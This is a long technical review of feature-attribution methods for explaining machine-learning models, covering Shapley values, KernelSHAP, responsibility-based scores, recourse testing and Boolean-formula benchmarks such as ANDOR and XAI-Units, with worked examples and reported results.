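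A better defence is that refused applicants may also want to know why they were refused. Age may be a true reason for a refusal even though nobody can change their age, and disclosing it could expose discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an example method for choosing principal reasons from the official commentary on the US rule, which is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For an additive scorecard, those gaps are exactly the negative Shapley values under marginal replacement.

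The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what the methods measure. Günther and colleagues likewise accept scores as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. That defence is much weaker for a letter that an applicant will spend months acting on. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes changing the definition of SHAP scores because, for some models, the existing scores are misleading about which features have more influence.

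To check whether a model uses a feature anywhere, analysts often average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with low averages. But a model can still depend on a feature with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that clearly depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP score is zero for every possible real input, because the model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs cancels the score.

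Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before calculating the scores, and to use the shuffled data as the background too. If a feature's exact score is zero throughout this extended range of inputs, the model doesn't depend on the feature there. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, an average absolute score of at most ε guarantees that some function without the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. This guarantee is loose, and with 20 features, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires an average absolute score of at most 0.000025.

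Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. They recommend other methods as a first choice for removing features, and see their result as a way to make an existing practice safer. The result concerns averages over many inputs, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems about a single input.

### Asking the model directly

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. If models A and B are equally likely, a score of 3 does not improve an applicant's decision about whether to seek a higher income. Running the model once at $6,000 gives the applicant enough information to decide.

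Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same practical conclusion: define the task, then test it with repeated model calls. This can work as follows:

1. State the hypothesis, including which changes to the feature are possible and how large an effect matters. An example is "no permitted change to this applicant's credit use would lead to approval".
2. Draw permitted changes at random and run the model on each.
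3. Reject the hypothesis if any of them has the effect.

A single success disproves the hypothesis. If there are none, how strongly the result supports the hypothesis depends on the number of queries. If a share q of the permitted changes has the effect, n independent draws all miss those changes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of changes with the effect | Queries for a 95% chance of finding one | Queries for a 99% chance |
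| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval. In their toy example, an applicant with three loans would be approved with two or none but refused with one, so the score for the number of loans is 2/3. On a version of the Give Me Credit data with continuous features, they estimated the score by sampling 500 permitted changes per feature for each applicant. If all 500 failed, they could be 99% confident that at most 1% of the permitted changes would succeed.

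The same experiment found real models that behaved almost as oddly as model B. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved after cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. For another, with a monthly income of $4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. A notice that listed only "income" would probably have led this person to try to earn more instead.

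A known limit on the model's steepness allows a stronger guarantee. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, the feature may change by up to 0.05, and an effect of 0.01 matters. An effect that peaks at 0.01 is then visible anywhere within 0.01 of the peak. This zone covers 0.02 of the 0.05 range, so each random query has at least a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance.

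That calculation uses Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the peak is not near the edge of the range. If the peak is at the edge, half of the zone falls outside the range, the chance per query drops to 20%, and it takes 11 queries to reach a 90% chance of finding the effect. Evenly spaced queries do better. Three of them, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, are certain to find the effect because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query.

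The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 random queries give over 90% sensitivity, but their formula gives 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. If the effect peaks in a corner of the range, random sampling could need about 22 million queries, while a grid with three values per feature needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and is certain to succeed. Testing the ten features separately takes 30 queries but misses effects that appear only when several change at once. The steepness of a trained network is also rarely known, so the table of shares is usually the more practical guide.

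For a spurious feature, the hypothesis usually concerns everyone the model might assess, so each query can pair a random applicant with a random new value for that feature. If 459 pairs produce no change in the prediction, an auditor can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of pairs would. The feature could still change predictions in rare cases, and the result applies only to the population the applicants were drawn from. Checks on the people in a dataset give no guarantee about others, so *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) offers a way to verify recourse over a whole region of possible applicants.

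Which changes are permitted matters as much as how many. Changing only the column a model is forbidden to use won't reveal whether the model relies on a proxy for it, and changing one feature alone may produce a person who could not exist. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) therefore samples changes along with their possible effects on other features. Even a correct answer about the model may be poor advice. *CERBO* (2026) points out that an action that reverses a decision need not improve the outcome the model predicts. For example, an action could get an applicant a loan without making them more able to repay it.

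Direct tests also need access to the model, which applicants rarely have. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outsiders who can only pool the decisions and explanations that people receive. With many features, checking whether the explanations match the model can take an impractically large number of cases, because each explanation may apply to a region that contains almost nobody else. The proof covers methods such as LIME but not SHAP, which doesn't define such a region. *XAudit* (2022) reports more promising results for auditors who can choose their own queries. In its experiments, receiving an explanation with each answer significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although its worst-case results were discouraging.

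## Defining the correct answer for a logical task

A benchmark for attribution methods needs a correct score for each feature, and real data don't come with one. Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with gates such as AND, OR and XOR, seem to avoid this problem. Twelve inputs have only 4,096 combinations, so a benchmark can include all of them, and a neural network can learn to label every one correctly. If an explanation then looks wrong, poor training can't be the reason.

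Knowing a function completely doesn't determine which attribution scores are correct, because several reasonable rules for deriving scores from a formula disagree when the formula mixes AND with OR.

### One formula, several answers

When all three inputs to the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ are 1 and removed features are replaced by a reference value of 0, the output is 1 if the kept features include x₃ or both x₁ and x₂, and 0 otherwise.

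| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| In the smallest sufficient set | no | no | yes |
| In some minimal sufficient set | yes | yes | yes |

Removing any one input leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out assigns zero to all three. The Shapley value averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. x₃ raises the output in two thirds of the orders, those in which it isn't added last. x₁ raises it only in the order x₂, x₁, x₃.

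An input's degree of responsibility depends on how many inputs have to flip together to change the output. Flipping x₃ alone doesn't change the output, but flipping x₃ and x₁ changes it to 0. Each input has to flip with one other to have an effect, so each gets 1/2.

A sufficient set guarantees the output whatever values the other inputs take. The smallest one here is {x₃}. The set {x₁, x₂} is also sufficient, and it is minimal because neither input is enough alone. A rule that reports only the smallest set therefore leaves out x₁ and x₂, even though together they guarantee the same output.

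Once a benchmark adopts one of these rules as its ground truth, the others become errors. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, adopt responsibility. They measure each method's distance from it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, P and R, that each add up to 1. With M as the midpoint between them, the formula in bits is

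JSD(P, R) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares that don't overlap. In the example, the Shapley shares are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), the responsibility shares are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the midpoint is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Each of the two sums is 0.082, so the divergence is about 0.08 bits. Even exact Shapley values therefore have a nonzero error on this benchmark, which more sampling can't remove.

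### Relevance as the power to change a gate

The 2025 benchmark extends the one in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020), whose generated datasets have 12 Boolean features and include all 4,096 possible rows. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each row comes with a list of its relevant features. The first few features determine the label, and the rest are irrelevant control inputs. In the XOR dataset, for example, the label is the XOR of the first two features.

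Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe a definition in which a feature is relevant if it is decisive for the gate it feeds into. In True AND False, only the False is relevant, because changing it changes the result. A method gets a row right if its highest-scoring features are exactly the relevant ones.

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tritscher and colleagues tested eight methods, many of which failed on XOR. The methods did better on "linear" formulas, which a single weighted threshold can compute, but their accuracy fell quickly as the formulas grew.

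The 2025 replication found the same pattern. On chains such as ((x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃) AND x₄, the accuracy of Shapley values fell from 0.704 with three variables to 0.486 with ten. On chains that alternate XOR and AND, it fell from 0.404 to 0.15.

The same attribution method can pass or fail on XOR depending on the replacement rule, so a failure isn't necessarily a fault in the method. Flipping either XOR input always changes the output, so both are relevant in every row under the definition. With a zero reference, exact Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0 for both inputs, the same as for the ten control inputs. With random bits as replacements, both inputs score 1/4 or −1/4 in every row and the control inputs score 0, so a ranking by absolute value would be perfect. Perfect accuracy on the 4,096 rows doesn't determine the network's output at a reference value that isn't a valid input.

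### Responsibility

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to how the 2020 definition treats True OR True. They argue that both inputs are important, but neither is decisive under the definition because either one can change on its own without affecting the result. In effect, the definition applies leave-one-out to each gate, so it misses redundant features just as leave-one-out does.

Their alternative comes from the theory of actual causation, which deals with whether one particular event caused another. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) describes responsibility as a measure of the causal strength of an explanation. To find a feature's responsibility, look for a set of other features, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

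- Flipping any or all of the features in the witness leaves the output unchanged.
- Flipping the whole witness together with the feature changes the output.

If the smallest witness has k members, the feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If no witness exists, it is 0. In True OR True, each input's smallest witness is the other input, so each gets 1/2. In False OR False, each input can change the output alone, so its smallest witness is empty and it gets 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't distinguish these two cases, because normalizing the scores gives each input a share of 1/2 in both.

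For formulas in which each variable appears only once, two passes over the formula are enough to calculate every responsibility:

1. Work up from the inputs and find the cost of each gate, meaning the smallest number of inputs that must flip to change its value. A single input costs 1. If changing either branch would change the gate, the gate's cost is the smaller of the two branch costs. If both branches have to change, it is their sum. If only one branch can change the gate, it is the cost of that branch.
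2. Work down from the output with a count that starts at 0. Where both branches have to change, add the cost of the other branch to the count. Elsewhere, pass the count on unchanged to any branch that can change the gate. An input that receives a count of c has responsibility 1/(1 + c), and an input that receives no count has 0.

In the three-input example, changing either x₁ or x₂ flips the AND gate, so that gate needs 1 change. The OR gate flips only if both its branches change, so it needs 2. On the way down, x₃ receives the AND gate's count of 1, which gives x₃ a value of 1/2. The AND gate receives x₃'s count of 1 and passes it on to x₁ and x₂, which also get 1/2. Running time grows linearly with the formula's length. When variables repeat, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues search the full truth table instead, which limits the benchmark to short formulas.

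They also propose B-ReX, a method that estimates responsibility using only the model's outputs. It divides the inputs into blocks, masks combinations of them, and finds the smallest group of other blocks that, when masked, makes the output depend on a given block. Every input in the given block gets a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of that group, or 0 if no such group exists. B-ReX then splits each block with nonzero responsibility and repeats the search inside it.

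### The 2025 results

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy and compared B-ReX with methods from Captum, a library of explanation tools. The table gives the share of rows in which the top features exactly matched the relevant ones. DeepLIFT and saliency use signals from inside the network.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | XOR AND XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX | 0.992 | 0.986 | 1 | 0.638 |
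| KernelSHAP | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Shapley values | 0.88 | 0.878 | 0.692 | 0.536 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.958 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| Saliency | 0.842 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.774 |

KernelSHAP did little better than guessing. If the XOR label depends on two of the 12 inputs, as in the 2020 data, picking two inputs at random identifies the correct pair in one of every 66 rows on average, an accuracy of 0.015.

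KernelSHAP and the "Shapley values" row below it estimate the same quantity and would agree exactly if every subset were included, so the gap between them must come from estimation or settings rather than from the definition of the Shapley value. The paper states only that the Captum methods ran at default settings. It doesn't give KernelSHAP's sample count or show how many samples would have closed the gap. The "Shapley values" row may not be exact either. The paper's discussion attributes errors in both rows to sampling, and 12 inputs have 479 million possible orders to go through for each data point.

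KernelSHAP can misplace credit when it draws too few subsets, as the earlier example of x₁x₂ + x₃ showed, and can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if a model computes x₁ AND x₂, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is all zeros, drawing only the subsets {x₁} and {x₂} gives the unused x₃ the whole score of 1. Sampling orders can't produce this error, because restoring x₃ never changes the output. In a task with ten control inputs, many features could wrongly receive credit this way.

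Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Shapley methods struggle with functions such as XOR, where the same input can raise or lower the output. This could explain part of the drop between AND and XOR in the Shapley row, but not KernelSHAP's results on AND and OR, where each input can only move the output in one direction.

The other experiment compared scores with responsibility on random formulas, ten for each number of variables from three to ten. "Monotonic" formulas used only AND and OR, and the rest also used NOT and XOR. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better.

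| Method | Monotonic, 3 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

KernelSHAP looks much better on this measure. Scores spread evenly over 12 inputs would be about 0.55 bits from a ground truth that divides importance equally among three of them, but KernelSHAP averaged 0.127 on three-variable monotonic formulas. Its very low accuracy in the first experiment may therefore be partly due to the all-or-nothing scoring, which counts one misplaced control input as a complete failure.

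B-ReX had the lowest divergence for every formula size, which is good evidence that it approximates responsibility well. But the benchmark also uses responsibility as the correct answer, so this result isn't evidence that B-ReX's explanations are better than Shapley values. The 0.08 bits in the three-input example is nearly as large as the Shapley row's average of 0.094 for monotonic formulas with three variables, but one example can't show how much of that average comes from the definition and how much from sampling. The treatment of negative scores also matters because the divergence applies only to shares of at least zero, and the paper doesn't describe how negative scores were converted.

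The top-feature results are a little more independent because they use the 2020 idea of relevance instead of responsibility. In these results, B-ReX did worse than both DeepLIFT and saliency on the formula that joins two XORs with an AND.

### Features outside every minimal reason

Another group of researchers starts from sufficient sets and concludes that Shapley values are the wrong basis for explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an early statement of this argument, calls a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. This sense of "relevant" differs from the 2020 benchmark's.

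*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example equivalent to x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at the input (0, 0, 1). The output is 0, and x₁ = 0 guarantees it, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set, and x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant. With random bits as replacements, the Shapley values are −0.417 for x₁, −0.042 for x₂ and 0.083 for x₃, so both irrelevant features get nonzero scores. The same happened in the earlier AND example at (1, 0), where x₁ scored 1/8 even though x₂ = 0 guarantees the output.

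Huang and Marques-Silva's most striking example has four inputs. The output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three inputs are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and changing x₄ would not change it because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1. But x₄ has the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

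Relevant features can also score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary inputs that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. Restoring x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but restoring it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ gets the full 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem.

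Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, measured how often rankings go wrong in two published decision trees. They counted inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of 768 inputs to the first tree (19.7%) and 82 of 486 to the second (16.9%). In five other classifiers, fitted to public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. All these figures assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which would not be true of real patients or customers.

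### Replies to the critique

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections, including that another definition of a minimal reason might justify the scores. They reply that a feature outside every minimal sufficient set is also outside every smallest sufficient set, so switching to the smallest sets would not make the feature relevant.

Another objection is that Shapley values have other versions, including ones that use a fixed reference. The critics report finding even more conflicts in their initial experiments with fixed references, but the result depends heavily on the reference. For x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at (0, 0, 1), a reference of all zeros gives every feature a score of 0, even though x₁ is the only reason for the output. A reference of all ones gives scores of −1, 0 and 0, which matches the logical analysis.

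The most important objection is that Shapley values and sufficient sets measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that they can't see any meaning Shapley values could have that wouldn't mislead people. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and regard their own examples as disproving it.

The scores are still meaningful because, with random replacements, they divide up the change in the expected output as someone learns the features one at a time. In the three-input counterexample, learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2, so x₃ influences v, and the property of Shapley values that Štrumbelj and Kononenko relied on still holds. The examples refute only the looser claim that a feature with a nonzero score is a reason for this particular output.

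The critics' first decision tree, which is medical, illustrates the difference. For one patient without petechiae (small spots on the skin), the petechiae feature scored −0.143, while vomiting and the type of area where the patient lived, which both appear in minimal reasons, scored only 0.045 each. For two other patients, having petechiae was enough by itself to guarantee the same prediction, so the negative score correctly shows that their absence counted against it. A doctor might want to know this, but would be misled by taking the score largest in magnitude as the main reason for the prediction.

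The critics' position has also changed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that the average includes some sets of features that it shouldn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributed the problem to the value function rather than to the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already kept the formula and replaced the value function. Other researchers have instead proposed power indices from the study of voting.

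In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. The resulting scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, and they also work when the classes have no numerical order. In the counterexample, x₁ gets 1 and the other two features get 0.

With Boolean inputs, responsibility is zero for the same features, because a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of flips that changes the output. But the two approaches still give different nonzero scores. For (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the sufficient sets are the sets that give an output of 1 with a zero reference. The corrected scores are therefore the ordinary Shapley values, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which count as wrong under a responsibility benchmark.

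Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with those from the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. The average overlap between the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the tabular datasets and was 0 on the digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is hard to reconcile with the 0.84 on the iris dataset. They also want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. The low overlaps are a reason to check any study that treated SHAP scores as reasons for a prediction, but they don't show that SHAP badly estimated the quantity it is designed to estimate.

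The correction also has drawbacks. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so a set of features that fixes the output in all but one of a million cases counts the same as the empty set. For numerical outputs, someone also has to choose how large a change must be to matter.

### A ground truth for plain gates

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of small tests, each pairing synthetic data with a network built by hand to behave in a known way. Users can build a network for any formula with AND, OR and NOT, but the package supplies correct scores only for a plain AND or a plain OR. Lee and colleagues explain that a reference is hard to define for formulas in general. Their networks represent True as 1 and False as −1, so their usual reference of 0 isn't a valid input.

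For the plain gates, they choose a reference that reverses the output, using all False inputs if the output is True and all True inputs if it is False. They then divide the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from the reference. If an AND gate has three False inputs among ten, each of the three gets a third of the change and the seven True inputs get nothing. The printed formula gives these shares the wrong sign when the output is False, but the software presumably uses the correct sign, because integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change, had zero error.

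These are the exact Shapley values for that reference. They are also proportional to responsibility, because all three False inputs have to flip to change the output, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. On a plain gate, then, the two definitions give values that differ only in scale.

The rule doesn't extend to every formula, as XOR shows. At (1, 0) the output is True, and both all-False and all-True inputs would reverse it. The all-False reference assigns all the credit to x₁, while the all-True reference assigns it all to x₂. At (1, 1) the output is False, so the rule requires an all-True reference, but that is the input itself, so no feature changes. For general formulas, the package instead uses infidelity, a measure that doesn't require a declared correct answer.

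The plain gates also give clearer evidence about KernelSHAP, because an exact calculation with the matching reference would have no error. In Lee and colleagues' tests of ten-input gates, KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355 on the hand-built AND network. This is a typical error of about 0.6 per input, when the gate's output can change by only 2 in total. A method that samples orders had a mean squared error of 0.010. The results for OR were almost the same (0.352 and 0.010). The gap was smaller on trained networks (0.187 and 0.045 for AND), but those networks only approximate the gates, so part of the error may come from the networks.

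## Reading the ANDOR experiments on trained networks

People define the exact correct score differently, but most would accept the weaker requirement that an input that determines the output should score higher than one that is irrelevant to it. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built a family of logical datasets called ANDOR to test whether attribution methods meet this requirement. In January 2025, they extended the tests to more datasets, methods and measures.

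### Datasets and networks

Most ANDOR formulas have two layers. AND, OR and XOR gates each read their own inputs, and a top gate combines the results. The datasets also include irrelevant control inputs. In one dataset, for example, the label is

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND (x₅ XOR x₆)

and x₇ and x₈ are controls. XOR here means that exactly one input is true. Each row of the table below describes one to three settings, and each setting comes in three versions, with AND, OR or XOR as the top gate.

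| Gates below the top gate | Inputs per gate | Values per input | Datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one AND, one OR, one XOR | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| one AND, one OR, one XOR | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| one AND, one OR, one XOR | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| two ANDs, two ORs or two XORs | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| none (four inputs feed the top gate) | – | 2 | 3 |

The 21 datasets are a little less varied than they look, because an AND of two ANDs computes the same function as a four-input AND. The same is true of OR.

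Each dataset contains every possible row. The formula above has 256 rows, and the version with four values per input has 65,536. Datasets that don't combine all three gates are smaller. The formula above is true in only 24 of its 256 rows, so Schwenke and Atzmueller repeated rows of the rarer class during training. With a tenth of the rows held out, the test set would have only two or three true cases.

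The networks were small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, in four configurations each. The 2025 paper covers 336 experiments with five folds each, or 1,680 original networks. It reports 404,880 trained networks in total, but nearly all the others were copies retrained on masked data, so the total overstates the number of independent tests. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those that did so on held-out rows.

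Three of the 14 attribution methods are perturbation-based: KernelSHAP, feature permutation and SHAP-IQ. The others, including integrated gradients, use gradients or other signals from inside the network. Five methods ran on only one of the two kinds of network, so the averages don't all cover the same models.

### What a score should mean

Schwenke and Atzmueller state their expectations as a list of assumptions. The main ones are:

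- An input with a higher score is more relevant to the output.
- If two inputs are redundant, at least one must count as relevant.
- Irrelevant inputs should not affect the ranking, and none should outscore an input that the output needs.
- After masking low-scoring inputs, the rest should determine the output for as long as possible.
- Equal scores in different rows should mean roughly equal importance.

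The last assumption matters only when combining scores from many rows. "Needed" inputs are those in a smallest sufficient set, so the benchmark adopts one of the competing definitions of relevance. But it only requires these inputs to outrank the controls, not to have exact scores. The controls' scores are also a better cut-off than zero, because many methods scored the controls well above zero.

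### Needed inputs below the controls

The first measure is the share of rows in which a needed input scores below the highest control. Suppose an AND gate has two true inputs, which score 0.6 and 0.1, and the two controls score 0.2 and 0. Both inputs are needed to make the output true, and the row fails because 0.1 is less than 0.2. If only the first input were false, it would guarantee the output by itself, so only it would have to outscore the controls. Random scores would fail 83% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

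The printed definition is ambiguous when there are several smallest sufficient sets. Schwenke and Atzmueller say they want to check whether a ranking matches one possible line of reasoning, which suggests that ranking one of these sets above the controls is enough.

A second measure counts individual inputs instead of rows and includes every input that carries relevant information, even redundant ones. The table gives averages that weight both classes equally.

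| Method | Rows with a needed input below a control | Relevant inputs below a control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 21.5% |
| Feature permutation | 35.1% | 27.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9% | 35.4% |

Integrated gradients did best of all 14 methods on both measures. No method was reliable in every scenario, and all of them had trouble with XOR.

These failures don't show that Shapley values rank inputs wrongly. Suppose a network outputs exactly 0 or 1 and random valid values replace the removed inputs. Restoring a control never changes the output, so its exact Shapley value is zero. If the formula uses only AND and OR gates, restoring a needed input can only move the output towards the predicted class, so its exact Shapley value for that class is above zero. Exact Shapley values would therefore pass in every row of the datasets built from such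 formulas, and any failures there must come from the trained network, the replacement values or the estimation.

Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the network. Its output is a real number, and changing a control can shift that number slightly without changing the predicted class. They found correlations between the scores of controls and relevant inputs, which were lowest for perturbation-based methods. They left this measure out of their rankings because it was hard to interpret. (The paper also prints its significance threshold as p < 0.5, which half of all chance correlations would pass.)

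The hand-built networks of Lee and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they replicate the logic of a formula directly. KernelSHAP still had large errors on them, so noise in trained networks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Sampling could be another cause. The 2025 paper doesn't state how many samples the estimators used. Its KernelSHAP came from the Captum library, whose current documentation, *KernelShap*, lists the default as 25 samples in the function's signature and 50 in the description. The largest ANDOR formulas have 12 inputs, which give 4,094 subsets besides the empty and full ones. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also ran Captum's KernelSHAP at its default settings on 12 inputs, so a small sample may explain part of its near-random accuracy in their test. Captum's default reference value is zero, which isn't a valid input to the ANDOR formulas because they use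 −1 for false and 1 for true.

Feature permutation here also differs from permutation importance, which gives one score per feature for a whole dataset. Captum's *Feature Permutation* shuffles an input within a batch of examples and can score each example by the change in its output. By default it shuffles only once, so a true-or-false input keeps its value about half the time. When it does, it scores exactly zero, however important it is. Averaging over many shuffles would remove this error, but the paper doesn't say whether the experiments did so.

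SHAP-IQ's result is even harder to interpret. Schwenke and Atzmueller used it to score pairs of inputs, then gave each input the largest score in its row of the table of pairs. Redundant inputs have negative interactions, and taking the largest score tends to discard negative values. A control gets the largest of several noisy estimates, which will usually be above zero. The 51.9% therefore reflects this way of condensing interactions and is weak evidence about Shapley values themselves.

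### Information in the masks

The next test masks every input that scores no higher than the highest-scoring control, then trains a new network on the masked data. If the scores are good, the remaining inputs should be enough to work out the label. But a network can also learn the label from the pattern of masks. The table shows how this could happen with a two-input AND gate.

| x₁, x₂ | Label | After masking | Label according to the truth table |
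| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, ? | undecided |
| 1, 0 | 0 | ?, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, ? | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The visible values determine the label in three of the four rows, which gives a "logical accuracy" of 75%. A retrained network can still reach 100%, because the pattern "1, ?" appears only when the label is 1. The gap of 25 percentage points measures how much the network learned from something other than the visible values. Some of this gap could come from guessing, since a coin flip on the undecided row would raise the expected accuracy to 87.5%. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore also calculated the gap after allowing for statistical guesses.

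The first gap averaged 22 points for integrated gradients, 37 for SHAP-IQ, 39 for KernelSHAP and 40 for feature permutation. After allowing for guesses, these averages fell to 14, 20, 17 and 4 points respectively. Guessing could therefore account for most of the gap for feature permutation.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also looked for where information leaked. Suppose masking turns two rows into "1, ?" and their controls differ. If the retrained network gives the two rows different labels, and those labels match the original network's, the information must have come from the controls. The usual cut-off masks every control, so this test needed lower cut-offs. KernelSHAP leaked least into the controls, at 6.4%, compared with 11.2% for integrated gradients and 14.3% for feature permutation. A similar measure covers leaks into gate inputs that should not matter for a particular row. Feature permutation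 had one of the worst results on it, at 46.1%, and KernelSHAP had 31.4%.

The 2024 experiments covered 12 methods and the nine datasets that combine all three gates. They had already shown that leaks into the controls were most consistent when the inputs had four values and the top gate was XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller concluded that attribution methods can encode the label in the order of the scores, and therefore called the methods "encoders".

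Some of this is unavoidable, because the inputs needed to explain a row depend on its label. A perfect explanation of AND keeps both inputs when the output is 1 but only one false input when it is 0, so the number of masked inputs alone reveals the label. High accuracy after retraining is therefore poor evidence of a good explanation. Logical accuracy is more informative because it depends only on which values remain visible.

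### A classifier made from scores

A neural network can't fully ignore an input, so Schwenke and Atzmueller also used a simpler classifier that can. The Global Coherence Representation (GCR) predicts the label from the attribution scores themselves. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, describe an earlier use of it with transformers' attention weights. With one score per input, it works as follows:

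1. For each class, find the average score that each value received at each position.
2. For a new row, look up the averages for its values and add them.
3. Divide the sum by the largest total that any row could reach for that class.
4. Predict the class with the highest result.

The GCR's fidelity is the share of rows in which it agrees with the network. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the procedure assumes the scores express how strongly a value belongs to a class. Even exact Shapley values can violate this assumption. The table shows the averages for a two-input AND, with random bits as replacements and each row scored by its effect on the predicted class.

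| Class | Average score for a 1 | Average score for a 0 | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3/8 | 0 (never occurs) | 3/4 |
| False | −1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

For the row (1, 0), the result is 3/8 ÷ 3/4 = 1/2 for true and 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4 for false. The GCR therefore wrongly predicts true, and it makes the same mistake on (0, 1). Its fidelity is 50%, although these scores rank every needed input above the controls. If the GCR uses the absolute values of the scores instead, the result for false rises to 3/4 and all four predictions are correct.

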